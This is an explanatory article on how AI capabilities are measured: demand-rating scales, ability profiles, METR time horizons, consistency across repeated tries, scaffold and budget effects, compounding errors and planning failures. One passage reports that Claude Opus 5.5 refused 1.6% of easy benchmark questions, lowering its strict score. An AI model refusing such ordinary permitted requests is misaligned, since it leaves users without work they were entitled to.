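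The next step is to find the level at which a model starts to fail. To measure Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, the researchers kept the 3,785 questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge. They plotted the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability level is the point where the curve crosses 50%, in this case 4.3. This isn't a sharp limit, since the model would still get many level-5 questions right and some level-3 questions wrong.

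This level depends less on the mix of questions than an average does. Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives the example of adding 500 copies of each of the hardest natural-science questions. Llama's average would drop from 62% to below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability of 4.3 would stay the same. The level also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, a benchmark's difficulty comes from how well the models do on it.

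The "volume" scale measures the amount of work and rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. METR's curve uses the same logarithm as its only measure of difficulty, while Zhou and colleagues treat it as a complication to separate from ability. Suppose an exercise has ten simple additions and counts as wrong if any answer is wrong. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, though none of the sums is harder. Someone testing whether the model understands addition should discount those failures, but a firm that wants its accounts done should count them, because avoiding an accumulation of small errors is much of the job.

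### What the ratings explain and predict

The ratings can explain why results on supposedly similar tests differ. Zhou and colleagues looked at a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, on four benchmarks that are all supposed to test reasoning:

| Benchmark | Score | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Low: typically 2 for quantitative and 1 for logical reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Higher reasoning demands than GPQA |
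| GPQA | 59.1% | Easier reasoning, but much scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Around 4, and sometimes 5, for reasoning |

The model's levels for quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5, which fits with it solving GSM8K problems easily but often failing on OlymMATH Hard. It did slightly worse on GPQA than on OlymMATH Easy, even though GPQA required easier reasoning. It probably lacked the necessary knowledge of science, which someone who saw only the two "reasoning" scores would have no reason to suspect.

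Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether the 20 benchmarks measured what their makers said they did. They looked for a wide range of demand on the intended abilities and low demand on all others, and no benchmark did well on both. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but its questions varied most in how much searching through text they required. The researchers chose the cut-offs for "wide" and "low" themselves, so the overall result matters less than examples like this one.

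The strongest evidence for the method is that it can predict success on new questions. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a simple statistical program on the model's past results, using only the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard each answer was to guess. They compared it with two programs that used the text of the questions instead. One was a language model fine-tuned for the purpose, and the other was a simpler program that used numerical representations of words.

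The figures below are averages across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. Each figure is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that a model got right than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. A figure of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| New questions come from | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word representations |
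|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predicted success no better than the fine-tuned language model, though training took four seconds per model instead of 300 hours. They predicted better on unfamiliar tasks, which matter more to anyone deciding whether to use a model for something new. On new benchmarks, their predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

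Prediction worked less well for the strongest model in the study. On new benchmarks the figure for OpenAI's o1 was 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the weaker GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and propose extending the scales from 5 to 10. The leading models of late 2026 would require this extension because they are far stronger than o1. The method avoids saturation in principle, but it still depends on people finding questions that the best models fail.

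The program learned from each model's record which combinations of ratings tend to go with failure. It never compared an ability profile with a question's demands, so its predictions don't show that a model has 18 separate abilities. The preprint reports that six of the scales predict about as well as the full set. The ratings therefore contain information about difficulty, but a much shorter profile might work just as well.

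### A language model as the judge of difficulty

Prunty and colleagues argue that using a language model to rate questions for language models is not circular, because the rater only applies a rubric, and human experts supply the judgment in it. Zhou and colleagues checked their rater, GPT-4o, against five people. On an index where 0.7 usually counts as good agreement, the people averaged 0.83 with one another, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with the consensus the people reached after discussion.

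That is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as people do. The successful predictions are further evidence, because careless ratings wouldn't help predict results on new benchmarks. But a rating could follow difficulty closely without measuring the ability it is named after. If questions that rate highly for "critical thinking" also tend to be long and obscure, the rating will predict failure whether or not critical thinking is the cause. Most of the ratings overlapped only moderately, though two pairs had correlations above 0.8. Zhou and colleagues count two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks would need a lot of one and little of the other. This is a sensible rule for writing rubrics, but a test can measure the two abilities separately only if it includes such tasks.

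### Eight dimensions and six systems

Prunty and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the approach to basic abilities needed at work. They listed 18, including planning, several kinds of memory, understanding other people, and object permanence (the knowledge that things continue to exist when out of sight). GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash both rated about 19,500 questions from 0 to 5 on each ability.

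The researchers dropped two of the abilities because the two raters disagreed so much about them. One was attention and self-control, and the other was prospective memory (remembering to do what one had planned), for which the correlation between the raters was −0.03. Losing prospective memory is unfortunate for anyone interested in long-horizon tasks, which depend on carrying out earlier plans. For the remaining 16 abilities, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81, with planning at 0.53.

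Hard questions tend to need many abilities at once, so a wrong answer rarely shows which one was missing. The researchers therefore merged abilities whose ratings rose and fell together, which left eight dimensions. One dimension, "action planning and simulation", combines planning with remembering procedures, imagining outcomes and spatial reasoning. The researchers note that merged abilities may occur in the same questions without being alike, so a low score on this dimension could come from trouble with either spatial reasoning or planning.

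To estimate a system's level on each dimension, the researchers had to assume how abilities combine. For every ability a question needs, they take the margin, which is the system's level minus the question's demand. They then use a rule between averaging the margins and counting only the worst one:

combined margin = −ln(average of e^(−margin))

chance of success = σ(combined margin + α)

Here σ is the logistic function, and α is a constant shared by all the systems. Suppose α is zero and a system exceeds one demand by 3 but falls short of another by 1. Averaging the two margins, 3 and −1, gives 1, or a 73% chance of success. Counting only the worst margin gives −1, or 27%. The researchers' rule gives about −0.33, or 42%. They chose this rule because it recovered the known profiles of 20 simulated systems well. They acknowledge that the simulation followed the same rule as the analysis, so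 it doesn't show that real systems behave this way.

They profiled three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three small OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini). The last column below gives each dimension's strongest correlation with another dimension in the estimates. The closer it is to 1, the harder it is to tell the two dimensions apart.

| Dimension | Average level | Accuracy on questions that need it | Strongest overlap |
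|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for facts | 5.59 | 59.0% | 0.27 |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% | 0.23 |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% | 0.40 |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8% | 0.33 |
| Memory for events | 3.23 | 56.0% | 0.31 |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% | 0.61 |
| Reasoning about causes and uses | 1.22 | 56.8% | 0.66 |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 45.8% | 0.73 |

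The evidence that AI systems are generally weak at planning is less strong than its rank, third from the bottom, suggests. Accuracy on questions that need planning was less than two points below accuracy on questions that need factual memory, mainly because nearly every question needs both. The large gap in levels comes from how the statistical model separates the two abilities, and the three lowest dimensions are also the three with the most overlap. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also a big exception, scoring 4.25 on planning, above its average of 3.70 across all dimensions. The other five systems averaged about 1.5 on planning.

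All six profiles had a similar shape, with larger differences between dimensions than between systems. The researchers conclude that current systems share strengths in knowledge and language and weaknesses in reasoning about actions and objects. This is plausible, since developers train on similar text and compete on similar tests. But the rubrics could produce the same pattern. The researchers don't assume that level 4 on one ability is as demanding as level 4 on another. If the rubric for object permanence were stricter than the one for factual memory, every system would look worse at object permanence. Giving people the same questions would help to separate these explanations, and the researchers hope to do that. Comparing two systems on a single dimension avoids the problem, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead in planning is a firmer result than how planning ranks against other abilities.

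The sample is also narrow. It includes no Claude models, which stood out from OpenAI's on agentic work in Epoch AI's analysis, and none of the leading systems of late 2026. The researchers note that their questions are mostly text and involve little long-horizon planning or interactive tool use. They think systems may differ more on these abilities than the profiles indicate.

### What 410 employees said their work requires

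A profile is more useful alongside a description of the job. Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six fields, from warehousing to programming, and kept 410 of 539 responses after quality checks. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five abilities an imaginary robot helper would need most. Planning, language and three kinds of memory (for facts, procedures and information in current use) received the most points for nearly every activity.

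The researchers combined these weights with the six profiles to score how well each system suited each activity. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18, followed by Gemini 3 Flash, so a single general score would have led to the same choice of system. The profiles made more difference among the lower-ranked systems. For example, GPT-4o-mini rose to the top of the lower group for building rapport because it was relatively strong in language and social cognition.

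The survey recorded how important each ability is to the work, but not what level of it the work requires. Prunty and colleagues therefore say their scores can help an organisation decide what to try out first, but can't show how likely a system is to succeed. People may also overlook abilities they use without thinking. Few employees chose object permanence, the systems' weakest ability, so the scores give it little weight even for jobs that depend on it.

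### Whether human categories fit

The three designs disagree about which abilities belong in a profile:

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Prunty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales | 10 | 18 | 8, merged from 16 |
| Planning | 1 point out of 100 | No separate scale | Merged with three other abilities |
| Working memory | 10 points out of 100 | No separate scale | Merged with three other abilities |
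| Speed | 10 points out of 100 | No separate scale | Not included |

GPT-5 got full marks for planning in one of these designs, while five of the six systems in another were weak at a dimension named after planning. The models and questions were different, so the results don't contradict each other. "Planning" in a profile can mean anything from solving a travel puzzle to finding a way through a maze, and readers need to see the questions to know which kind was tested.

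Hendrycks and colleagues give working memory and speed a combined fifth of the marks because they are part of human intelligence. In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues call such categories "not very insightful" for AI. They drew on a list of abilities meant to apply to people, animals and machines, and they don't assume that abilities are correlated in models as they are in people. Their scales have also passed the more demanding test of helping to predict results on new benchmarks. Researchers can use a reasoning scale to predict a model's failures without believing that the model "reasons" as a person does.

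Predicting how well a model will do a job is harder when the job is described by what it requires of people. Human programmers rely heavily on planning and on remembering procedures, so a survey of programmers will give those abilities a lot of weight. A model might write the same program mainly by drawing on patterns in its training data, in which case a low planning score would be a poor reason not to use it. Prunty and colleagues, who raise this example, accept that their framework can't resolve the problem on its own and that researchers will have to compare its scores with how systems perform once organisations start using them.

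## How success rates, human baselines and test conditions change an estimate

Any estimate of what a system can do depends on how often it must succeed at a task to count as able to do it. The ADeLe method sets a model's ability at the difficulty level where it gets half the questions right. METR publishes time horizons for 50% and 80% success, and most benchmarks report the share of tasks solved on one try.

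Suppose two systems attempt the same 100 tasks and both score 90% on one try. System A always solves 80 of the tasks and solves the other 20 half the time. System B has a 90% chance on every task. If a task counts only when the system succeeds five times out of five, their expected scores are:

A: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 81%

B: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

If one success in five tries is enough, both score above 99%.

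A's user can learn which 20 tasks to check and skip the other 80, while B's user has to check everything. But B's errors are easier to remove. If the tasks were yes-or-no questions, taking the majority answer from five tries would raise B's score to 99% and leave A's at 90%.

GPT-5 was closer to A. It always solved about a third of METR's tasks near its 50% horizon, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If "sometimes" means half the time, GPT-5 would solve 50% of these tasks on a single try and 34% on all five of five tries. A system with an even chance on every task would drop from 50% to 3%. According to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis that ignores such differences between tasks of the same length makes the 80% horizon roughly ten times too long.

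### Humanity's First Exam

Researchers at Google built a benchmark to measure this kind of consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three variants. The variants change the names, order or layout and may have different answers, but they need the same skill.

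Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The researchers used those six tries to estimate the chance that four tries would all succeed, dividing the number of ways to pick four correct answers by the number of ways to pick any four. Five correct answers out of six give an estimate of 5/15, or a third, and three or fewer give zero. They then multiplied the estimates for the four questions in a family, so a model that gets 23 of its 24 answers right receives a third of the credit for that family.

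Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's "ceiling", what it can do at least once in several tries, from its "floor", what it does every time. In their main results, the model gets 16 tries at each family of questions, four on each question. The ceiling is the chance that at least one answer is correct, and the floor is the chance that all 16 are. They argue that ordinary benchmarks mainly measure the ceiling and hide weaknesses in the floor.

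| Model | One try | Four out of four on the same question | 16 out of 16 across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to succeed. All five had a ceiling of 100%. Small differences on one try can become large under the stricter rule. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 must succeed.

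The strict scores would be much lower if failures were spread randomly across questions. A model with a 97.8% chance of success on every try would get 16 out of 16 only about 70% of the time, but GPT-6.2 Astra does so 92.4% of the time. Like system A, it fails mostly on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Its chance of at least one success in four tries at a question is 97.9%, hardly more than its chance of four successes, so asking it again would rarely help.

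This complicates the researchers' conclusion that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. One correct answer in 16 is enough for full marks on the ceiling score, so a model that gets one variant wrong every time still looks fully capable. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but got the other three questions wrong only 11 times in total. The researchers had checked that all four questions followed the same logic and had unambiguous answers. So some of the gap between ceiling and floor seems to reflect missing abilities, though very narrow ones.

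Visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way something points, make up 73% of the wrong answers. A language model sorted the errors, and a second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. Pictures appear in 58% of the questions, which explains part of the 73%, but the models were also less consistent on those questions. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with pictures.

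The researchers kept a question only if at least one model from a test panel had failed it, so the benchmark concentrates on known weak spots and its scores don't measure how often models fail everyday requests. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the researchers finished collecting questions, but answers from some of the tested models still influenced the later checks that decided which questions to keep.

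### Which people to compare with

To check that the questions were easy, Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. These people were right 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on one try, although the models' scores also include variants of the questions.

Even the 90.8% is probably a little high, because a question stayed in the benchmark only if at least three of those same four people had solved it. On the 315 candidate questions, people were right 80.3% of the time. Each person answered only once, so no human score is comparable to the models' 86% for answering correctly on all 16 tries. If people's mistakes were random, 90.8% accuracy on one try would mean getting all 16 right about 21% of the time, though people are probably more consistent than that.

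A reviewer attributed all the mistakes on the final questions to the people answering them, not to the wording or the answer key. Someone who wants to know whether people *can* do these tasks may reasonably ignore careless mistakes, but an employer deciding whether software would make fewer mistakes than the current staff should count them.

The mix of questions also affects whether people or models score higher, because they find different things hard. On the candidate questions, people scored 76% on mathematics and following procedures, their weakest area, and 84% on vision, their strongest. On the final set, the models averaged 98% on mathematics and procedures and 83% on vision. Adding vision questions to a test therefore improves people's results relative to the models', while adding procedural tasks such as sorting lists helps the models.

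The choice of comparison group matters even more on specialist tests. On GPQA, specialists score far higher than PhDs from other fields, so a model can beat the PhDs from other fields and still trail the specialists. The average adult is a sensible comparison for a tool meant for the general public, and students are the right one for a college worried about coursework. An expert who wants to delegate work in their own field needs to know how the model compares with other experts.

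The people in METR's comparison group are most like freelancers hired for one job. METR says most of these contractors went to one of the world's top 100 universities. Those who did the software tasks had more experience than those who did the machine learning or cybersecurity tasks, so "an hour of human work" reflects somewhat different levels of experience across the task set. METR expects that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than these contractors.

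### Failed attempts and time limits

Estimates of how long a task takes people also depend on how unfinished attempts are counted. Suppose four engineers attempt a task. Two finish, in four and six hours, and the other two give up after eight. METR takes the geometric mean of only the successful times, which gives about 4.9 hours, even though half the engineers hadn't finished after eight.

METR left out people's failed attempts because they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. It mentions survival analysis as an alternative, a method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. This method would treat an unfinished eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises METR's horizons by 28% to 47%. For the same model performance, a two-hour horizon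 would become roughly two and a half to three hours.

The contractors' incentives make their failures hard to interpret. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR allowed and encouraged contractors to abandon tasks when they were stuck. METR also generally limited them to about eight hours. Some who gave up might have finished with more time or better pay, which supports METR's caution about counting failures. But the time limit also excludes slow successes from the average, especially on long tasks, so the average times for those tasks are probably too short.

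The average time of successful attempts estimates how long a task takes someone who can do it. A firm that hires a freelancer without knowing whether they will succeed also pays for failed attempts, so its estimate should include them.

Since people fail too, an estimate could instead compare a model's success rate with the human rate at each task length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* does this by fitting one curve to the success rates of METR's contractors and another to each model's. The horizon is the task length at which the two curves cross, so up to that point the model succeeds more often than people. On this measure, horizons have doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

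The method is very sensitive to the human data. If the two curves fall at nearly the same rate, a slight change in either can move the crossing point enormously. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports that figure, more than 800,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5. The same model's horizon drops to 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks. The measure's author replies that the expected date for reaching human level moves much less, from early to late 2026. Even if that is right, the horizon itself is too unstable to use in deciding what work to give the model.

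### Tools, scaffold, budget and prior exposure

An agent with poor tools can fail a task that it understands. In March 2025, the best horizons on computer-use tasks were about 50 times shorter than in other domains, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Poor tools were one possible cause. The paper introducing OSWorld, a benchmark where agents work from screenshots, had attributed 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent that could select a button by name would avoid that problem.

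However, horizons were about as short on WebArena, where agents receive the structure of a web page as text, so better clicking alone would probably not have closed the gap. METR also compared different kinds of task, not the same tasks with and without a tool, so the 50-fold difference does not measure how much the tools hindered the agents. In 2026 METR gave poor perception as one reason for the gap, which fits the visual errors in *Humanity's First Exam*.

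The effect of a scaffold is easier to isolate, because researchers can keep the model and the tasks the same. When METR moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to the open-source Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. The scaffold, including the prompts, differed between the two. These are the estimated horizons for three of the models:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
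| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 30% longer than o3's in one column and more than twice as long in the other. Some of this variation is chance. The difference in task scores between scaffolds was statistically significant for GPT-4o and o3 but not for Claude, and on METR's larger task set o3's horizon was nearly the same with both scaffolds. ARC Prize's two scaffolds made a far bigger difference to GPT-6 Astra, perhaps because one preserved the model's earlier reasoning during long games.

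A token budget limits how much text a model can produce, including its reasoning before an answer. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 29 tokens of reasoning per answer at its low setting and 6,616 at its high one. It solved every task at least once at both settings, but the extra reasoning made it more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved in all 16 attempts from 63.1% to 80.5%.

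Nearly all of that gain came from text and symbols. The model's strict score on mathematics and procedures rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its strict score on vision rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. More reasoning doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture. Some models gained nothing overall. Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% at its low setting and 85.8% at its highest, which used more than twelve times as many tokens. A buyer comparing the two models at their highest settings wouldn't learn that Gemini 4 Neon does just as well at its low setting.

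Prior exposure usually raises a score because the model may remember an answer or have practised on similar questions. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7 when METR left out tasks with public text, although METR didn't conclude that the model had memorised them.

Familiarity with a question can also cause errors. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model answered the well-known version of a question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a famous riddle even after a change to the riddle has made that answer wrong. On a test made only of standard riddles, the same habit would produce correct answers. To limit models' exposure to the benchmark, the researchers published only 112 of its 544 questions.

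### Matching the test to the question

A laboratory that wants to know whether a model could help somebody build a weapon should test it under the conditions where it performs best. An attacker can choose the scaffold, use a large computing budget and try again after each failure, so one success in many tries may be enough to matter. The same conditions suit mathematical research, where a proof checker can reject failed attempts and keep the one that works. METR usually provides some of these conditions. It tries each model on a small practice set, chooses a scaffold that suits the model and fixes failures that seem to come from the setup, but it uses the average success rate rather than the best of many tries.

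A system that will run unsupervised needs a much stricter test. The evaluator should use the same scaffold, tools and budget that the organisation will use, and should repeat each task in several versions. Refusals and unfinished answers count as failures, even if the model could have completed the task. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its tries on *Humanity's First Exam*, which lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. A researcher studying what the model can see in a picture might reasonably leave those refusals out, but for a customer waiting on an order, a refusal delays it just as a wrong answer would.

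METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates above 98%, especially where mistakes are costly and hard to spot. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Simple arithmetic gives a similar number, since an agent that fails 1% of the time would still complete all 300 tasks about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

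Many organisations will choose something in between, with a person checking the work. For them, the effort of finding and repairing a failure matters as much as how often failures happen. METR warns that if a better agent needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. An organisation can measure this effort only by timing its own staff as they give the agent work, wait for it and check the results.

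## Why long-horizon planning can score far below short tests

A model that answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly looks nearly perfect on a short test. If a job consists of 100 steps of the same difficulty and one mistake ruins it, the same model will finish the job only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Some of the gap between short tests and long tasks may be no more than this arithmetic. Researchers have also proposed three other explanations, and each makes its own prediction:

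| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Small errors build up | Success falls as the task gets longer, even when the instructions spell out every step |
| The model chooses each step without weighing its later consequences | Bad early choices cause most failures, and simulating the consequences first prevents them |
| The model loses track of the situation | The same model does better with better notes or memory |
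| The test gets in the way | The same model succeeds once it has more room to answer, or suitable tools |

A simulated company's bankruptcy could fit any or all of these explanations. The most informative experiments therefore change one thing and hold the rest fixed.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never repairs one. Its chance of completing t steps is then p^t. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for t gives:

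number of steps = ln s / ln p

If every step of a task must succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from this formula. Raising a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score on a short test but lets it finish tasks ten times longer. METR's time horizons can therefore keep doubling while scores on short benchmarks barely move.

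The researchers also tested whether models fail at carrying out a plan even when they don't have to make one. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so errors could come only from execution.

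They ran this test on Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two 2025 families of open models, with instructions to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

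Accuracy on each new turn also fell as the task went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the conversation so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals. They checked only whether the model did the next addition correctly, starting from whatever total the record showed. With a fully correct record, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the record rose. The researchers call this "self-conditioning". Language models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, which may be another mistake if the text is already full of them.

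The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer. They did just as well at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right result instead of a likely continuation. Or they may have ignored their earlier answers, which their written reasoning never mentioned. For models without such reasoning, deleting the earlier turns from the input helped, but telling the model to check its work did not fully solve the problem.

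Another version of the test gave the model many words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps. By late 2025, then, reasoning models rarely made simple slips, at least on steps as uniform as these. The steps in running a business vary far more in difficulty, and some mistakes there can be corrected.

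### A constant failure rate, tested against measured horizons

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Nobody can count the steps in a task such as debugging a program, so he measured a task's length by the time it takes a person. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

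The half-life is the agent's 50% horizon, and it determines all the others. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times as long, or about a third. The 90% horizon is about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's estimates of the 80% horizon make it possible to test the prediction of a third:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant rate | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
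|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | almost 4 hours | a little over 1 hour |

The prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, but much too long for the two later models. METR found in its original paper that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

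Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a newer analysis of METR's data, which uses a more flexible curve:

chance of success = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the human time for the task, λ stretches or shrinks the curve, and k controls how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, and most were near 0.6. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be 44 minutes, which is closer to METR's figure of 27 minutes but still too long.

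A falling failure rate might mean that agents become more reliable as a task goes on, but it could also come from mixing different kinds of task. Suppose some tasks contain an obstacle that the agent can't handle and others don't. The agent fails the tasks with the obstacle however short they are, so success drops quickly at first and then levels off, even though the agent never becomes more reliable. Ord warned about this mixing in his original essay.

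A model's 50% success rate at a given task length probably reflects, in large part, a mix of tasks it consistently solves and tasks it consistently fails. METR found that GPT-5 got the same result on every attempt at about two-thirds of the tasks near its 50% horizon, which would rarely happen if its failures were random slips.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data is also hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate. At a constant rate, an agent that succeeds on 95% of two-minute tasks should succeed on only 46% of half-hour tasks (0.95¹⁵), but they found that the two were almost equally difficult. Stray failures on easy tasks also distort the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. Without them, Claude Opus 4.6's ratio would be more than a fifth instead of about a tenth.

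People's success also falls more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts. Ord notes that the people METR hired succeeded at about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. They may have been better at repairing their mistakes. The group also included stronger and weaker people, which alone would make the combined curve fall more slowly.

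When work must almost never fail, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. Ord's revised curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. He concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

### Choosing each step without looking ahead

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that agents often pick the wrong step because it looks best at the time. The arithmetic of small errors doesn't cover this problem, since it applies to an agent that can identify the right step but occasionally slips. In the wholesale simulation SMB Bench, an agent that ranks its options by their immediate effect will keep underfilling restaurants' orders, even if it judges that effect accurately, because the lost business comes later.

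They support this with a mathematical argument. For any scoring rule that prefers action A to action B, one can construct a situation where A leads to nothing and B leads to an arbitrarily large reward. An agent that follows the rule will choose A and miss the reward. It may still miss the reward if it keeps several promising partial plans instead of one, because B may rank too low to be kept after the first round. But in some of these situations, an agent can get the full reward by simulating what follows each action, even just one step ahead.

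In their main diagnostic experiment, Wang and colleagues used questions that a model answers by following links between facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. They supplied a map of facts that always contained a valid route. They used the same language model throughout, Llama 3.1 8B, and changed only the method of choosing a route. As the number of links increased, accuracy fell quickly when the model chose one link at a time and more slowly when it simulated possible routes first.

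The researchers then set the first link for every method. All the methods did equally well when that link was correct, and all of them failed when it was tempting but wrong. This is good evidence that early choices caused the difference between the methods.

FLARE, a proposed remedy, simulates several possible futures and uses the outcomes to choose the next action. It takes only that action before planning again. With FLARE, Llama 3.1 8B often beat the much larger GPT-4o, which used ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

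It is still unclear whether current models choose in the short-sighted way the argument describes. The proof covers agents that ignore later consequences when they score their options. A reasoning model can write "if I spend the cash now, I can't pay the staff on Friday" before it acts, which is a form of lookahead. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 without the training in long reasoning that later models have. Its lookahead also used the exact rules of the environment, whereas a real wholesaler has no exact model of how customers will react.

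### SokoBench and the 25-move limit

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested planning with a simplified version of Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Each map is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction. The model has to write out the complete list of moves before seeing the result of any, and one move too many or too few counts as a failure.

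The corridors ranged from 5 to 100 squares. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, all reasoning models from 2025, did fairly well on short corridors, but their accuracy dropped consistently once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. According to the paper's abstract, this may reflect a "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity".

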